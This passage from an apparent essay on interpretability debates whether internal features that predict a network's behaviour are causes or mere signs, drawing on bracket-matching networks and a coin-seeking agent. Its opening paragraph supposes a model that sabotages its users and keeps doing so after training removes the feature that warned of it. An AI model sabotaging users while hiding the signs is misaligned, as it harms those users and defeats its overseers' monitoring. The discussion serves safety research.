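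Anyone who plans to change a system, whether realist or instrumentalist, has a reason to care whether a feature that predicts sabotage also causes it. For a realist, a feature that doesn't cause sabotage can't be the goal, though it might lead investigators to whatever causes both the feature and the sabotage. An instrumentalist can still use the feature to predict sabotage. But suppose the developers train the model until the feature disappears. If it was only a sign, the model may sabotage its users just as often as before, and the warning will be gone. A careful instrumentalist must also predict what the model will do after this training, and so needs to know whether the feature was a sign or a cause.

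Experiments give some support for focusing on causes even when nobody plans to change the system. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which features that caused a model's behavior on familiar data predicted its errors in simulated new conditions better than non-causal features did. They also cite Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who inspected a model's attention patterns, inferred how it might fail and constructed a visual illusion that confirmed their explanation.

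Changing part of a system can also mislead investigators. Li and colleagues compare this to the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which can activate p53, a gene that suppresses tumors. Cells in which this response is defective are more likely to survive the editing, so a researcher may unknowingly study an unusual group of cells. Disabling part of a network can similarly mislead if other parts compensate for the loss on familiar inputs.

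The main practical difference between realists and instrumentalists is when they stop investigating. An instrumentalist whose predictions keep succeeding across varied tests has no obvious reason to continue, whereas a realist will still want to know what produces the behavior. Continuing is probably better for systems whose most dangerous behavior nobody can safely test, because all the successful predictions come from other situations. But an instrumentalist can also continue as a precaution, without concluding that the system has a goal.

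### Internal evidence from familiar conditions

Internal evidence may also fail in new conditions, because investigators usually collect it in familiar ones. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* discusses a version of this problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel described in biology and the social sciences. For example, scientists may use animals to learn whether aflatoxins, poisons made by molds, cause cancer in humans. The animal tests help only if the poisons act similarly in both species. But if scientists can check this only by finding out what the poisons do to humans, they no longer need the animals.

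Someone who studies a network seems to be in the same position. To know whether a structure will work the same way on new inputs, they would have to observe it on those inputs. In Li and colleagues' bracket networks, only 77% of the heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings still did so on new ones. Li and colleagues also cite research on language models in which features that influenced behavior on one kind of data did not always do so on another.

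This weakens the case for internal evidence, but behavior observed in familiar conditions has the same weakness. Researchers who study networks also have an advantage over those who study animals, because they examine the same system whose behavior they want to predict. Unless someone trains the network further, its parameters stay the same, and only the input and the resulting activations change. Attention on familiar strings did give Li and colleagues some indication of how their networks would judge new ones.

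If investigators could show a network the whole new situation, they could observe its output without interpreting its internals. Internal evidence is most useful when they can reproduce only part of the situation. For example, they might show the coin agent a picture of a coin on a ledge, without its usual surroundings, and check whether the coin detector still responds. They could then test separately whether a signal from the detector changes the agent's moves. If the detector failed to respond, this could show that the agent would not turn aside for the coin in a complete level. Positive results on both tests would not prove that it would turn aside, since something else in the level might interfere.

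Interference is a particular problem for someone who thinks they have found a system's goal. A realist could be right that a structure is a goal and that it guides the system in every familiar situation, but still predict the wrong behavior in a new situation because another part of the network takes control. A leftover circuit apparently did this in some of the bracket networks.
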